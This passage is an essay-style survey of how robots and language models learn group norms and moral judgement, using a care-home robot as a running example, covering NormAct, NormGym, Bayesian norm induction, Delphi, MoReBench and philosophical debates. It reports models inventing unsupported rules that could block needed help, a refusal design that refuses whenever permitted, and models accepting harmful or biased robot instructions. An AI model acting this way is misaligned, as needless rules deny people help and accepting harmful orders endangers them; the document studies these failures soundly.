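*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "knowing–doing gap" for cases where models give good answers about a situation and then act badly in it. The tests above seem to show a wide gap. The stories covered both queueing and offering a seat to an older person, and models answered about 95% of the questions about the stories correctly. In NormAct, however, they joined the queue in only 9.3% of trials and offered the seat in only 7.3%.

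Those figures make the gap look larger than it is. The two tests used different models, and the first question about each story was "What is the norm?", which told the model that a norm applied. The queue result also stayed low when the prompt stated the rule, so much of that failure must come from something other than overlooking the rule.

The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because the models, scenes and goals stayed the same. Compliance rose by 19 points when the prompt named only a general kind of norm, so in roughly a fifth of trials the models apparently had knowledge that they didn't use unprompted. The true share could be higher, since a vague reminder may not elicit all of that knowledge. The evidence is much weaker for washing the bowl, where compliance stayed at zero with the reminder and reached 42.7% only when the prompt stated the rule.

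Even when the models knew a norm, failing to follow it may not mean they overlooked it. A model trained to follow instructions might recognise that people usually put mops back and still leave the mop out because nobody told it to move the mop. A more direct test would show the same model the same scene twice, asking once for a plan and once whether leaving the mop on the floor is acceptable. Zhao and colleagues didn't do this. A gap between knowing a norm and acting on it also can't explain failures on norms that a model had no chance to learn beforehand. Newer models still have difficulty with such norms in *NormGym* (2026).

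The easiest remedy for a developer is to put a standing reminder in the planner's prompt. A broad reminder more than doubled Gemini's joint success without reducing the share of goals it reached. But the reminders in NormAct were specific to the task, and a robot that fetches tea, mops floors and enters bedrooms would need one that covers all three.

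## Learning the norms of an unfamiliar group

A standing reminder can only help a model recall a norm it has already learned. Suppose the robot moves to a second care home, where blue cups must stay in the lounge. Nobody remembers why, the rule isn't written down, and staff tut at anyone who carries one out. The model couldn't have learned this rule from its training data, so the robot has to work it out from how people there behave.

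Even familiar norms depend heavily on the place. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) showed people photographs of eight everyday scenes, such as a library and a jogging path. Participants accepted an action 97% of the time when other people had listed it as permitted in that scene, but only 66% of the time when it came from the list for a different scene.

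In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell describe normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust future actions. They distinguish it from normative compliance, a commitment to following the rules. A robot could be competent without being compliant if it used its knowledge of what annoys staff to break rules only when nobody was looking. They argue that designers can't program normative competence in advance as a list of rules, because no list covers every situation and groups keep revising their norms.

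### Why groups enforce pointless rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if obeying it brings nobody else a direct material benefit. Obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit, does benefit others in this way. A silly rule can still matter a great deal to the people who keep it.

The main example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men spend four hours or more a day on their arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke the feathers over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used 9, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A robot that watched them and copied only the useful steps would make a working arrow but break the group's norms. The best evidence that these are norms is that the others mock the one man who uses bright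 feathers and makes his arrows far too long.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors used a simulation to show why silly rules might be worth enforcing. In groups of 100, some members punish rule-breakers and others never do. Membership is beneficial only if more than half of the members are punishers, and people leave when they stop believing that punishers are the majority. Silly rules give members more chances to see who still punishes rule-breakers. The researchers lowered members' confidence in this majority in groups where 60% were punishers. When silly rules governed 90% of interactions, about three-quarters of the groups survived, with about half their members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members. When the share of punishers fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

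The benefit appeared only when silly rules took little effort to enforce and members were unsure of each other. The simulation offers a possible reason for silly rules, but it can't show that this is why real groups keep them. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to simulated agents that learn by trial and error.

A robot can't work out a silly rule from its purpose, but it still needs to tell silly rules from important ones. When it moves to a new home, it should expect the rule about blue cups to change and the rule about keeping fire exits clear to stay. If the fire alarm goes off, it should hurry residents out even if they are breaking the rule about cups.

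### What the newcomer has to work out

*NormGym*, a test of this ability, puts the problem in mathematical terms. A hidden norm $n$ classifies every move as permitted ($w_n = 1$) or not ($w_n = 0$), and other members sanction the moves it doesn't permit:

$$\omega = 1 - w_n(s, a, s').$$

Here $s$ is the situation before the move, $a$ is what everyone does, $s'$ is the situation afterwards, and $\omega$ is 1 if there is a sanction. The newcomer sees all of these but not $n$. A forbidden move is still physically possible. For example, a blue cup fits through the lounge door as easily as a white one.

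Suppose the robot sees a visitor carry a blue cup out of the lounge before lunch, and a nurse tells him off. At least four rules would explain the reprimand. The robot then sees three more people leave with cups, and nobody objects.

| Who left, and with what | No cups may leave | Visitors may not take cups out | No cups may leave before lunch | Blue cups may not leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, white cup, after lunch | Ruled out | Possible | Possible | Possible |
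| Resident, white cup, before lunch | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
| Visitor, white cup, after lunch | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |

Only the blue-cup rule fits all three observations. The robot has narrowed four possible rules to one without breaking any of them, and after the first telling-off it learned only from watching people behave acceptably. A combined rule, such as "visitors may not take cups out before lunch", is still possible. Seeing a visitor leave with a white cup before lunch, without being told off, would rule it out.

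The robot can eliminate rules this way with certainty only if staff react to every breach. If they react to half of them, each sighting that draws no reaction at least halves the odds of the rules it contradicts, so the robot needs more sightings.

### Methods for inferring a norm

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) turns this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. The learner starts with a list of possible norms and a low probability for each. It assumes that everyone else knows the norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests. As it watches others act, it updates the probability of each norm by Bayes' rule.

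An action that goes against the actor's own interests is especially informative about norms. In the simulated world Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used, agents gather apples, so when an agent walks around a neighbour's apples, that is evidence of a norm against taking them. People seem to reason similarly. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) reports that a model of this type predicted people's inferences very well in two scenarios.

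The learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps, with 68 possible norms to consider. When five norms were in force, it became at least 95% confident of 83% of them on average. Earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, which meant about nine false norms alongside four true ones. For example, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted, because it had never seen anyone move in those conditions. In fact, the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. It also tended to miss a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed.

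In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle focus on thin or contradictory evidence. They attach an interval $[\alpha, \beta]$ to each norm, where $\alpha$ is the weight of evidence for it and $1 - \beta$ is the weight against. The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represents the remaining uncertainty. A robot that knows nothing about a norm has the interval [0, 1], while one with plenty of evenly divided evidence has something close to [0.5, 0.5]. An ordinary probability of 0.5 would describe both, but the first robot should watch or ask, while the second should check whether the norm depends on something it has overlooked.

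In a simplified version of their method, each new source moves both ends of the interval by a weight $p$:

$$\alpha' = (1-p)\,\alpha + p\,e, \qquad \beta' = (1-p)\,\beta + p\,e,$$

where $e$ is 1 if the source supports the norm and 0 if it opposes it. With $p = 0.2$, one supporting source turns [0, 1] into [0.2, 1], and an opposing one then turns that into [0.16, 0.8]. After ten sources the interval is only about 0.11 wide, whichever way they pointed. The robot could give a librarian more weight than a running child.

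Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle describe learning by observation, but they gave their algorithm people's direct answers about whether an action was permitted. A robot that only watches would first have to work out what each person's behaviour implies about the norm. Later systems also learn by instruction or by asking. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) has the robot Pepper learn separate intervals for each type of scene, partly by choosing what to ask about. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) records how common an act is separately from how people judge it, which helps with acts that many people do but most disapprove of.

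Another approach infers constraints from demonstrations. The algorithm is given people's goal and looks for routes they would be expected to use but don't. Suppose there are four equally good routes across a lounge, and ten residents cross it without any of them walking past the piano. If all four routes were allowed, the chance of this would be $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, so a rule against walking past the piano becomes much more plausible. This approach doesn't require the robot to see anyone sanctioned, which is useful in a group where everyone follows the rules. But it requires a good model of what people want, and it can infer a rule where people are only avoiding a draught.

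Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner can only find norms that are already on its list, and nobody would have thought to include one about blue cups. Language models could remove this limitation because they can generate a new rule whenever the existing ones fail.

### Fifty invented norms

NormGym tests how well language models learn the norms of an unfamiliar group. Its world is a flat grid laid out as a café, a library or one of eight other public places. The model controls a newcomer who moves among simulated people with their own errands. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model can't succeed by recalling real customs. Some restrict where people may go ("no one may leave through the bottom door") or when they may move. Others set the shape of a queue or reserve seats for people with a certain shirt colour. At least one of the simulated people ignores the norm, and anyone who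 breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see, so there is always a violation to learn from.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn, and after each one it can revise a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. It then uses its final statement in a series of tests where the shortest route to its goal always breaks the norm. The table shows the percentage of these tests that ended in joint success.

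| | Same café | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B (best small model) | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its score, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. In NormAct, however, models often broke rules that the prompt had just stated. Moving around a grid is probably easier than turning a rule about queues into a robot's plan.

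Fifty people each attempted two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The researchers used the best result for each norm as the human figure. This shows that people can solve the tasks, but a typical person would presumably score lower.

The models also had different strengths. Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of tests on queue shapes and 30.3% of those on sharing out seats and space, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.8% and 48.5%. A single average would therefore be a poor guide to how well either model handles a particular rule.

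### Learning mostly from their own sanctions

The models' statements of the norm improved most after the models themselves were sanctioned, less after they saw someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw people behave acceptably. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps, even though they kept breaking the norm after that and so kept getting evidence.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of a person from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other people make 173 such moves without a sanction, but it dropped the rule only when one of its own moves received a red X. Since NormGym sanctions every breach, a single one of those 173 moves should have been enough to reject the rule. Even if the group punished only one breach in 20, the chance of all 173 going unpunished would be $0.95^{173}$, or about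 1 in 7,000.

The way the researchers set up the models may explain part of this pattern. Each model's prompt stated in words when that model had been sanctioned, but other people's sanctions appeared only as marks in the picture. The model's memory also held only the last ten steps and a few earlier ones that involved sanctions, so it lost older evidence of acceptable behaviour. The memory limit can't fully explain the 173 moves, though, because about 30 of them were in memory at any time if they were spread evenly.

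Most human participants said they had learned by watching others, or equally from others and from their own mistakes. A care-home robot that learned the way the models did would learn each rule only by offending someone, even if residents demonstrated it all day.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, helped only a little. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best training combined choosing permitted moves with judging other people's moves, and raised joint success from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 tests). The model still barely revised its beliefs after watching others. Larger models might gain more from the same training.

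### Copying habits that aren't rules

A newcomer that does learn from others has to avoid treating everything they do as a rule. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models discussing exam questions. Two established members followed an invented norm, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble", and answered "No response." to a newcomer that didn't. The newcomer was a small model that could have a second, often larger, model edit its messages to fit the norm. Keeping a record of past discussions wasn't enough for it to learn the norm, even with a Claude Sonnet model. Adding a separate step to infer the norm or imitate the members' style helped a lot.

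Wynn and colleagues then gave the established members personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and the models that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer wrote that the rule also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". When the researchers limited messages to 200 words and added wordy quirks, such as opening with a sonnet, the best model's accuracy and its norm-following both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying has a greater downside.

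NormGym gives a more favourable result for a stronger model. The researchers took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly and gave all the simulated people an irrelevant habit, such as always using the same exit. The model still scored perfectly on six. But these norms were easy for it, and other results show that strong models also invent rules. In Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% of the separate rules were unsupported additions. Often these would only make a robot fussy, but an unnecessary ban on entering an area could stop it from reaching a resident who needed help.

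### How real groups are harder

Disapproval in a care home is less obvious than a red X, and a robot may not recognise a frown as a sanction. Disapproval can also come late. If a nurse remarks at the end of her shift that the robot upset someone at breakfast, the robot has to work out which of several hundred actions she means. "No response." in the discussion experiment is closer to real disapproval, because it shows that something was wrong without showing what it was.

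Members of a real group also disagree. The day staff may allow blue cups in the garden while the night staff don't. A robot that pooled everything it saw would conclude that the rule applies only some of the time, when it needs to learn that the rule depends on who is on duty. The robot also has to work out whom a norm covers. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* studies how people infer this from evidence, but a robot has the further problem that it is neither staff nor resident and may see nobody in its position to learn from.

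The norms in NormGym stay fixed, but real norms change, so how quickly a robot should forget old evidence is a design choice. Suppose a robot using the interval method is sure of a norm. If each new source has a weight of 0.2, four contrary sources bring its belief below one half. With a weight of 0.05, it takes 14. The higher weight would let the robot learn sooner that the home had dropped its cup rule, but the robot could also wrongly conclude this after one birthday party where guests broke the rule.

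Some norms are unjust, and a newcomer shouldn't adopt them. In one NormGym norm, only people with the same shirt colour may occupy a marked area at the same time. An agent gets full marks for learning and following this norm. That is reasonable in a grid simulation, but the same ability would let a care robot learn and follow a norm that residents with foreign accents don't get the window seats. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that agents built to dislike breaking norms can help perpetuate harmful ones. If the robot follows the seating norm, the next newcomer sees one more member treating it as normal.

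The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute suggests a partial safeguard. Small groups belong to larger ones, whose rules limit what the small groups may enforce. In the United States, for example, a religious community may shun members who dress immodestly, but it may not physically abuse children. A robot could likewise check what it learns in the lounge against the home's written policy and the law. This check would flag the seating rule if the policy bans discrimination, but it would miss an unkind custom that no policy mentions.

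## Moral judgement

To object to an unkind custom that no policy mentions, a robot would have to judge for itself that the custom is wrong. It can't learn this by watching what the group rewards and punishes, because the group approves of the custom.

### Wrong even without a rule

The psychologist Elliot Turiel proposed distinguishing moral norms from conventional ones by asking whether an act would still be wrong if no rule forbade it. In studies from the 1970s and 1980s, he and his colleagues found that young children usually said hitting was wrong even if the teacher allowed it. The same children thought clothes forbidden by a dress code would be fine in a school without one.

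By this test, the ban on taking blue cups out of the lounge is a convention, because the manager could drop it. Keeping residents with foreign accents out of the window seats would be unfair even if everyone else in the home approved. A robot that could tell the two apart would object to the seating rule in any home. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, suggests that having moral concepts at all plausibly requires being able to draw this distinction.

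The test assumes that people condemn harmful acts whatever the rules are, and condemn harmless ones only where a rule forbids them. But in 1993, Haidt, Koller and Dias found that many of their participants in Brazil and the United States, especially poorer ones, condemned harmless but offensive acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, even if local custom allowed them. In 2007, Kelly, Stich and colleagues found that custom can also affect how people judge harmful acts. Their participants were much readier to accept an officer whipping a sailor 300 years ago, when this was normal practice, than today.

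A convention can also protect someone. Suppose the blue cups hold thickened drinks for residents who have trouble swallowing. Moving them could then be dangerous, even if no rule forbade it. Since nobody in the home remembers the reason for the rule, the robot can't be sure of the answer to Turiel's question without finding out who might be harmed.

### Acceptable answers and good reasons

A robot could also pass Turiel's test by repeating what people usually say about hitting and dress codes. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for the right reasons). The distinction comes from Haas and colleagues, who call the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem.

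A robot's reasons for a decision start to matter when the situation changes. Suppose a robot refuses to give a resident's purse to her nephew. If it refuses because it has learned not to hand over other people's belongings, it will also refuse when she wants him to have the purse so he can pay the hairdresser. If it refuses because she seems frightened of him, it will hand over the purse on a day when she is plainly at ease.

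Haas and colleagues identify two more difficulties, summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Moral judgements depend on many considerations, and a model has to set aside the irrelevant ones. Language models can also argue from several incompatible moral standpoints without holding any steadily. A robot might defend the resident's freedom one day and her family's peace of mind the next. Each answer could be acceptable, but the resident would not know which to expect.

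### Consent, reluctance and threats

The nephew asks for the purse, and the robot asks the resident whether to hand it over. "Yes, give it to him," she says. She may say this warmly while reaching for her coat, because they are going shopping. She may sigh as she says it, because she would rather refuse but doesn't want an argument. Or she may say it quickly, without looking up, while he stands over her with a hand on her shoulder.

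Consent is free and informed agreement by someone capable of making the decision, and it changes what other people may do. If she consents, the nephew is borrowing her purse. Her sigh doesn't necessarily change that, since people often agree to things they dislike, such as injections. If she agrees only because he has threatened her, he is stealing it. The words are the same each time, so a robot that worked from a transcript would treat a theft as a loan. Hearing her voice might not be enough to correct this, since audio models often follow the words when the tone contradicts them.

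Semler describes someone who knows that causing pain counts against an action but has trouble recognising pain in people's faces. Similarly, a robot might know that a threat invalidates consent but still hand over someone's purse because it didn't detect the threat.

Even a robot that reads voices and posture very well would miss some threats. The nephew may have threatened the woman by telephone the night before, and a frightened woman can sound cheerful. She may also be relaxed because she doesn't understand what she is agreeing to. The robot could also raise a false alarm, since her stiff shoulders may be due to arthritis. Even visible distress doesn't show that something is wrong. Véliz (2021) points out in *Moral zombies* that a robot with a rule against making people cry would not vaccinate children.

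The robot shouldn't conclude from the resident's posture that her nephew is a thief. It could say that it will bring the purse shortly, then ask her again when he is out of the room, or fetch a nurse. If her consent was genuine, this delays her by only a few minutes. Asking her in front of him whether he has threatened her would be worse than useless, because she would have to deny it.

### The parts of moral competence

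Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, divide moral competence into five elements. Applied to the purse, they are:

- **Norms.** The robot needs to represent the norm that nobody may take her money without her free agreement, along with the norms that compete with it, such as doing what she asks.
- **Moral vocabulary.** It needs concepts such as "consent", "threat" and "blame" to think and talk about these norms.
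- **Judgement.** It has to assess what the nephew is doing, including how sure it is and whether he might have an excuse.
- **Action.** It has to choose something that respects the norms, such as waiting, and carry it out.
- **Communication.** It has to explain and justify what it did.

An explanation gives the robot's actual reason, for instance that it waited because a man was gripping a woman's shoulder. A justification shows why that was a good reason. Language models can produce both fluently, but a fluent explanation can still be false. Some of the models in Social Genome, for example, cited tones of voice that they couldn't hear.

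### Checking an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, propose five questions for a robot to answer before it accepts an order:

1. Do I know how to do it?
2. Am I physically able to do it?
3. Can I do it now, given my other goals?
4. Does my role oblige me to do it for this person?
5. Does it violate any norm?

The last two questions combine into a rule that the robot's software can apply:

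$$\text{obl}(\alpha,\varphi) \wedge \neg\,\text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi) \Rightarrow \text{goal}(\alpha,\varphi).$$

A robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission not to. In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot called Nao stands near the edge of a raised surface, and its operator tells it to walk forward. Nao knows how to walk, is able to, and has no other task. It is obliged to obey because the operator counts as its superior, and it has not yet detected any danger, so it accepts the goal. But the walking routine checks the sonar before moving, detects no surface ahead, and stops. Nao then refuses and says that there is no support ahead.

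When the operator repeats the order, the result is different because Nao now believes there is an edge in front of it. Under its rules, walking off an edge may harm it, and any agent may decline to do something unsafe. The order fails the fifth check, and Nao objects that walking is unsafe. The operator then promises to catch it. Nao treats this as an exception to the rule about edges and walks when it is given the order again.

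The design doesn't check whether the operator means the promise, so an operator who lies could get the robot to walk off a table. The rule also makes the robot refuse whenever it is allowed to, whereas people sometimes agree to things they are free to refuse, such as a nurse accepting an optional extra shift.

The resident's order to hand over her purse would probably pass all five checks, because the robot can do it and she is entitled to decide. The order would fail the fifth check only if a developer had written a rule about coerced orders and the robot could detect coercion. Briggs and Scheutz present their work as a proof of concept. In other demonstrations, the robot refused to walk into an obstacle and refused an order from someone without the right role, but they had not yet run trials with ordinary users.

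### Tests of moral judgement in language models

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, an early attempt to get moral verdicts from a language model. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million crowdworker judgements about everyday situations, taken from earlier datasets. In a 2025 version of the work, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they describe Delphi as predicting the moral judgements of people in the United States. They report that it generalised better than off-the-shelf language models but had limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases.

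*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that many of Delphi's verdicts weren't moral ones. Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and said Mormons shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. A robot trained like Delphi would have no way to tell whether an act was cruel, unhealthy or merely against house rules, so it couldn't apply Turiel's test.

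*MoReBench* (2025) tests a language model's moral reasoning instead of its verdict. It has 1,000 dilemmas, and 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the reasoning. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and another language model grades the answers. To check that the criteria don't favour one side of a dilemma, the researchers had experts argue for opposite conclusions. The two sets of arguments scored about the same.

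The table shows the percentage of criteria that 14 models satisfied in their recorded reasoning.

| | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

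The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at anything else. Developers work hard on this, and it is probably also easier, since a model can avoid harmful advice by saying very little. Scores were almost unrelated to the models' results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning.

The rankings of these 2025 models mean less than they appear to. Longer reasoning meets more criteria, which probably explains why the largest model in a family never came first. Some companies also release only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may omit considerations the model took into account.

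MoReBench doesn't solve the facsimile problem either, because a model can mention all the right considerations and then answer on some other basis. Across the 14 models, the correlation between the quality of the reasoning and of the final answer was 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and neither figure was statistically significant.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise moral tests in general for using scenarios that already point out the morally relevant facts, and most tests for not checking whether a model notices that it needs more information. They would score separately how well a model identifies the relevant facts, notices missing information, weighs the facts and reaches a judgement. Both faults matter a great deal for a robot, because a written scenario might state that "the nephew has threatened her", while a robot would have to notice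 the hand on her shoulder and realise that it needed to know more.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests for consistency, so it doesn't need an agreed right answer. It changes details that shouldn't matter morally and checks whether the model still picks out the same moral features. In the purse example, one might change the colour of the nephew's coat. This works well for catching an erratic model, but a model that overlooked the threat every time would also be consistent. Consistency is also the wrong target where people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models fail to reflect the range of human opinion on such dilemmas.

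### Tests of models that control robots

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presents ASIMOV, a set of safety questions that Google researchers built partly from hospital injury reports. They tested whether models judge a robot's possible actions better when given a "constitution", a list of written rules. With the best machine-written constitution, models agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more than with no constitution or a human-written one. These tests are mainly about physical danger, so a constitution that keeps a robot from putting bleach near food may not help it interpret gestures, facial expressions or contradictory speech.

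*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (preprint 2024, journal version 2025) tested language models on tasks a robot might have, such as deciding how close to stand to someone, what facial expression to show, or whom to help in a rescue. The researchers varied the descriptions of the people involved. Models labelled people described as "mute" or "gypsy" untrustworthy, but not those described as "able-bodied" or "European". Models also accepted harmful instructions, including one to take away someone's mobility aid.

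No robot carried out these instructions, and current models may well refuse more of them. But harmful instructions don't always sound harmful. "Put that walking frame in the store room" sounds like tidying up, unless the robot notices that the woman in the chair can't stand without it.

### Whether moral judgement can be programmed

Some philosophers think that better tests and better rules will never be enough, because moral judgement can't be written down. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made this argument about autonomous weapons, and the blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out its steps. In a more general form:

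1. A machine can make moral decisions properly only if it can replicate human moral judgement.
2. Programmers can build moral judgement into a machine only by reducing it to an exhaustive list of principles.
3. No such list is possible.
4. So machines can't make moral decisions properly.

The third premise goes back to John McDowell's 1979 essay *Virtue and Reason*, which argued that a moral outlook can't be captured in rules. Véliz's example of the crying children shows why this is plausible. A programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but will have to add another when someone must tell a widow that her husband has died. A person with good judgement handles the new case without needing a new rule.

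This is a strong objection to Nao's rules, which cover little besides edges. It is much weaker against systems that learn from cases, because the second premise is false for them. Delphi, for example, learned from 1.7 million judgements that nobody had written up as principles. Semler makes a similar reply to Purves and his co-authors, arguing that uncodifiability is a problem with one way of programming machines.

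A defender could answer that a trained network is still a program, so its judgement is codified in its weights. But this uses "codified" in a different sense from the third premise. McDowell's point was that no one can state morality as a set of principles to follow, and billions of numerical weights aren't principles in that sense. To rule out learned systems, the defender would need to show that no computation could reproduce moral judgement, and examples of exceptions to rules don't show that.

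A better objection to learned systems is that they may draw the wrong lesson from their examples. Children learn what "cruel" means while living among people who correct them, whereas a model has only the examples. In NormGym, even strong models added rules that their observations didn't support, which is some evidence of such errors. This is a reason to expect mistakes, but people who learned morality in the ordinary way also make them.

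The first premise is also questionable. A robot that calls a nurse whenever money is involved may behave acceptably without replicating anyone's judgement, as long as it recognises those situations.

### Whether a moral agent must have feelings

Véliz doubts that machines will ever fully replicate human moral judgement. But she argues that even a being that behaved exactly as people do wouldn't be a moral agent if it felt nothing. She calls such a being a moral zombie. In her view, a being that feels nothing can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. Suppose a woman asks a robot to get off her foot because it hurts. The robot may move, but it has no idea what pain is, so Véliz doubts that the woman's pain is its reason for moving. She compares such machines to psychopaths, who are often intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but lack remorse and sympathy.

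Semler replies that the robot could know everything about pain except how it feels. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how pain affects them, and that causing it is bad. If the robot then moves because it believes hurting her is wrong and wants to avoid doing wrong, it acts for a moral reason. Semler thinks psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents who understand moral reasons but aren't moved by them.

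The disagreement between Semler and Véliz depends on what it means to want something. Semler follows a common view that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and a machine could have that without feeling anything. Véliz thinks this leaves out the caring that makes a consideration matter to someone. No test of behaviour could settle the question, because the imagined being behaves just as people with feelings do. Semler argues only that a moral agent without feelings is possible, not that any present robot is one.

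In 2021, Véliz supported her argument by claiming that you can't persuade an algorithm with reasons and can only reprogram it. That claim is less convincing now, because current language models change their plans when someone gives them a reason in words. She could still say that they process the words without appreciating the reason, but the contrast with people is less obvious than it was.

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam, who has to decide whether doctors should keep treating his comatose father. Adam asks an app trained on the work of professional ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well. Most people would find this shallow, though they wouldn't mind if he used an app to calculate his mortgage. Sparrow concludes that a moral decision belongs to a particular person, who can't pass the remorse to anyone else if it turns out badly.

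He also argues that moral advice gets its weight from the life of the person who gives it, and from the face, eyes and voice that show whether they mean it. Machines have no such life, and nobody could tell whether a machine's show of remorse was genuine. Making robots more expressive wouldn't solve this, because a designer can give any robot a sorrowful face.

*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) changes the story so that Adam can't decide and is running out of time. An AI called Hal has observed him long enough to predict what he would choose in light of his own values. Asking Hal now seems much less shallow, and Adam is still responsible for the decision. Gogoshin adds that people more often fail to do what they know is right than fail to know it, and that a machine may be less prone to weakness of will. She also suggests that a machine might detect and act on what matters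 morally without being capable of remorse.

Her story shows that a machine can be a useful adviser. Sparrow could largely accept this, since he allows that a machine can advise the way a book can. The story is a weaker objection to his claim about remorse, because Hal has nothing at stake in whether Adam's father lives.

In an earlier paper about autonomous weapons, Sparrow argued that when such a machine does wrong, there may be nobody it is fair to punish. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that robots should be able to recognise and respond to people's blame. This ability would be useful in a care-home robot whether or not the robot deserves blame, because a resident's anger is often the first sign that it has done something wrong.

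Véliz worries that calling machines moral agents would let the people who build and deploy them escape responsibility. This would be a good reason to keep holding those people responsible even if Semler were right about what is possible. Sparrow accepts that machines will have to act in morally serious situations anyway. If the robot gives the purse to a nephew who has threatened his aunt, Sparrow would hold its designers or the care home responsible, even if they couldn't have foreseen the situation. He thinks that may be a strong reason not to use the robot at all when the stakes are high enough.

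## Interpreting politics

Nearly everyone would agree that the nephew shouldn't threaten his aunt to get her purse. Political disputes often lack that kind of agreement. Suppose the care home holds a residents' meeting about who gets the window seats, and the robot takes the minutes. One resident says the only fair rule is first come, first served. Another wants priority for people who can't go outdoors, and a third wants a rota. The robot can't look up the norm, because the residents are still arguing about what it should be.

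The robot also can't assume that everyone wants to be understood. A resident who hopes to chair the committee may say only that the seats should be "shared fairly", which all three can support. If researchers turned the meeting into a test, whoever marked one of the three rules as the fair one would be taking a side.

### Words that people can't stop arguing about

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie proposed the term "essentially contested concept" for ideas such as democracy and social justice, whose proper use is always open to dispute. Such a concept expresses approval, so every side wants to claim it. It also has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders. Someone who says "bank" can clear up any confusion by explaining that she means the river bank, but if she explains what she means by "fair", people can still dispute her definition.

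Freedom is a good example. A conservative may say that a tax cut makes people freer, because the state takes less of what they earn. A social democrat may say that the health service those taxes pay for makes people freer, because illness no longer limits what they can do. This is roughly the difference between what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty (nobody interferes with you) and positive liberty (you are in control of your own life). A model that had learned only the first definition would mark the social democrat's sentence as a mistake.

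### Reasons to be unclear

Strategic ambiguity means deliberately choosing words that listeners with different views can each take as agreeing with them. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the Conservative prime minister Theresa May said that "Brexit means Brexit", which committed her to leaving but not to any particular terms. Labour's 2017 manifesto accepted the result and promised to keep the benefits of the EU's single market, so voters on both sides could find something in it to support.

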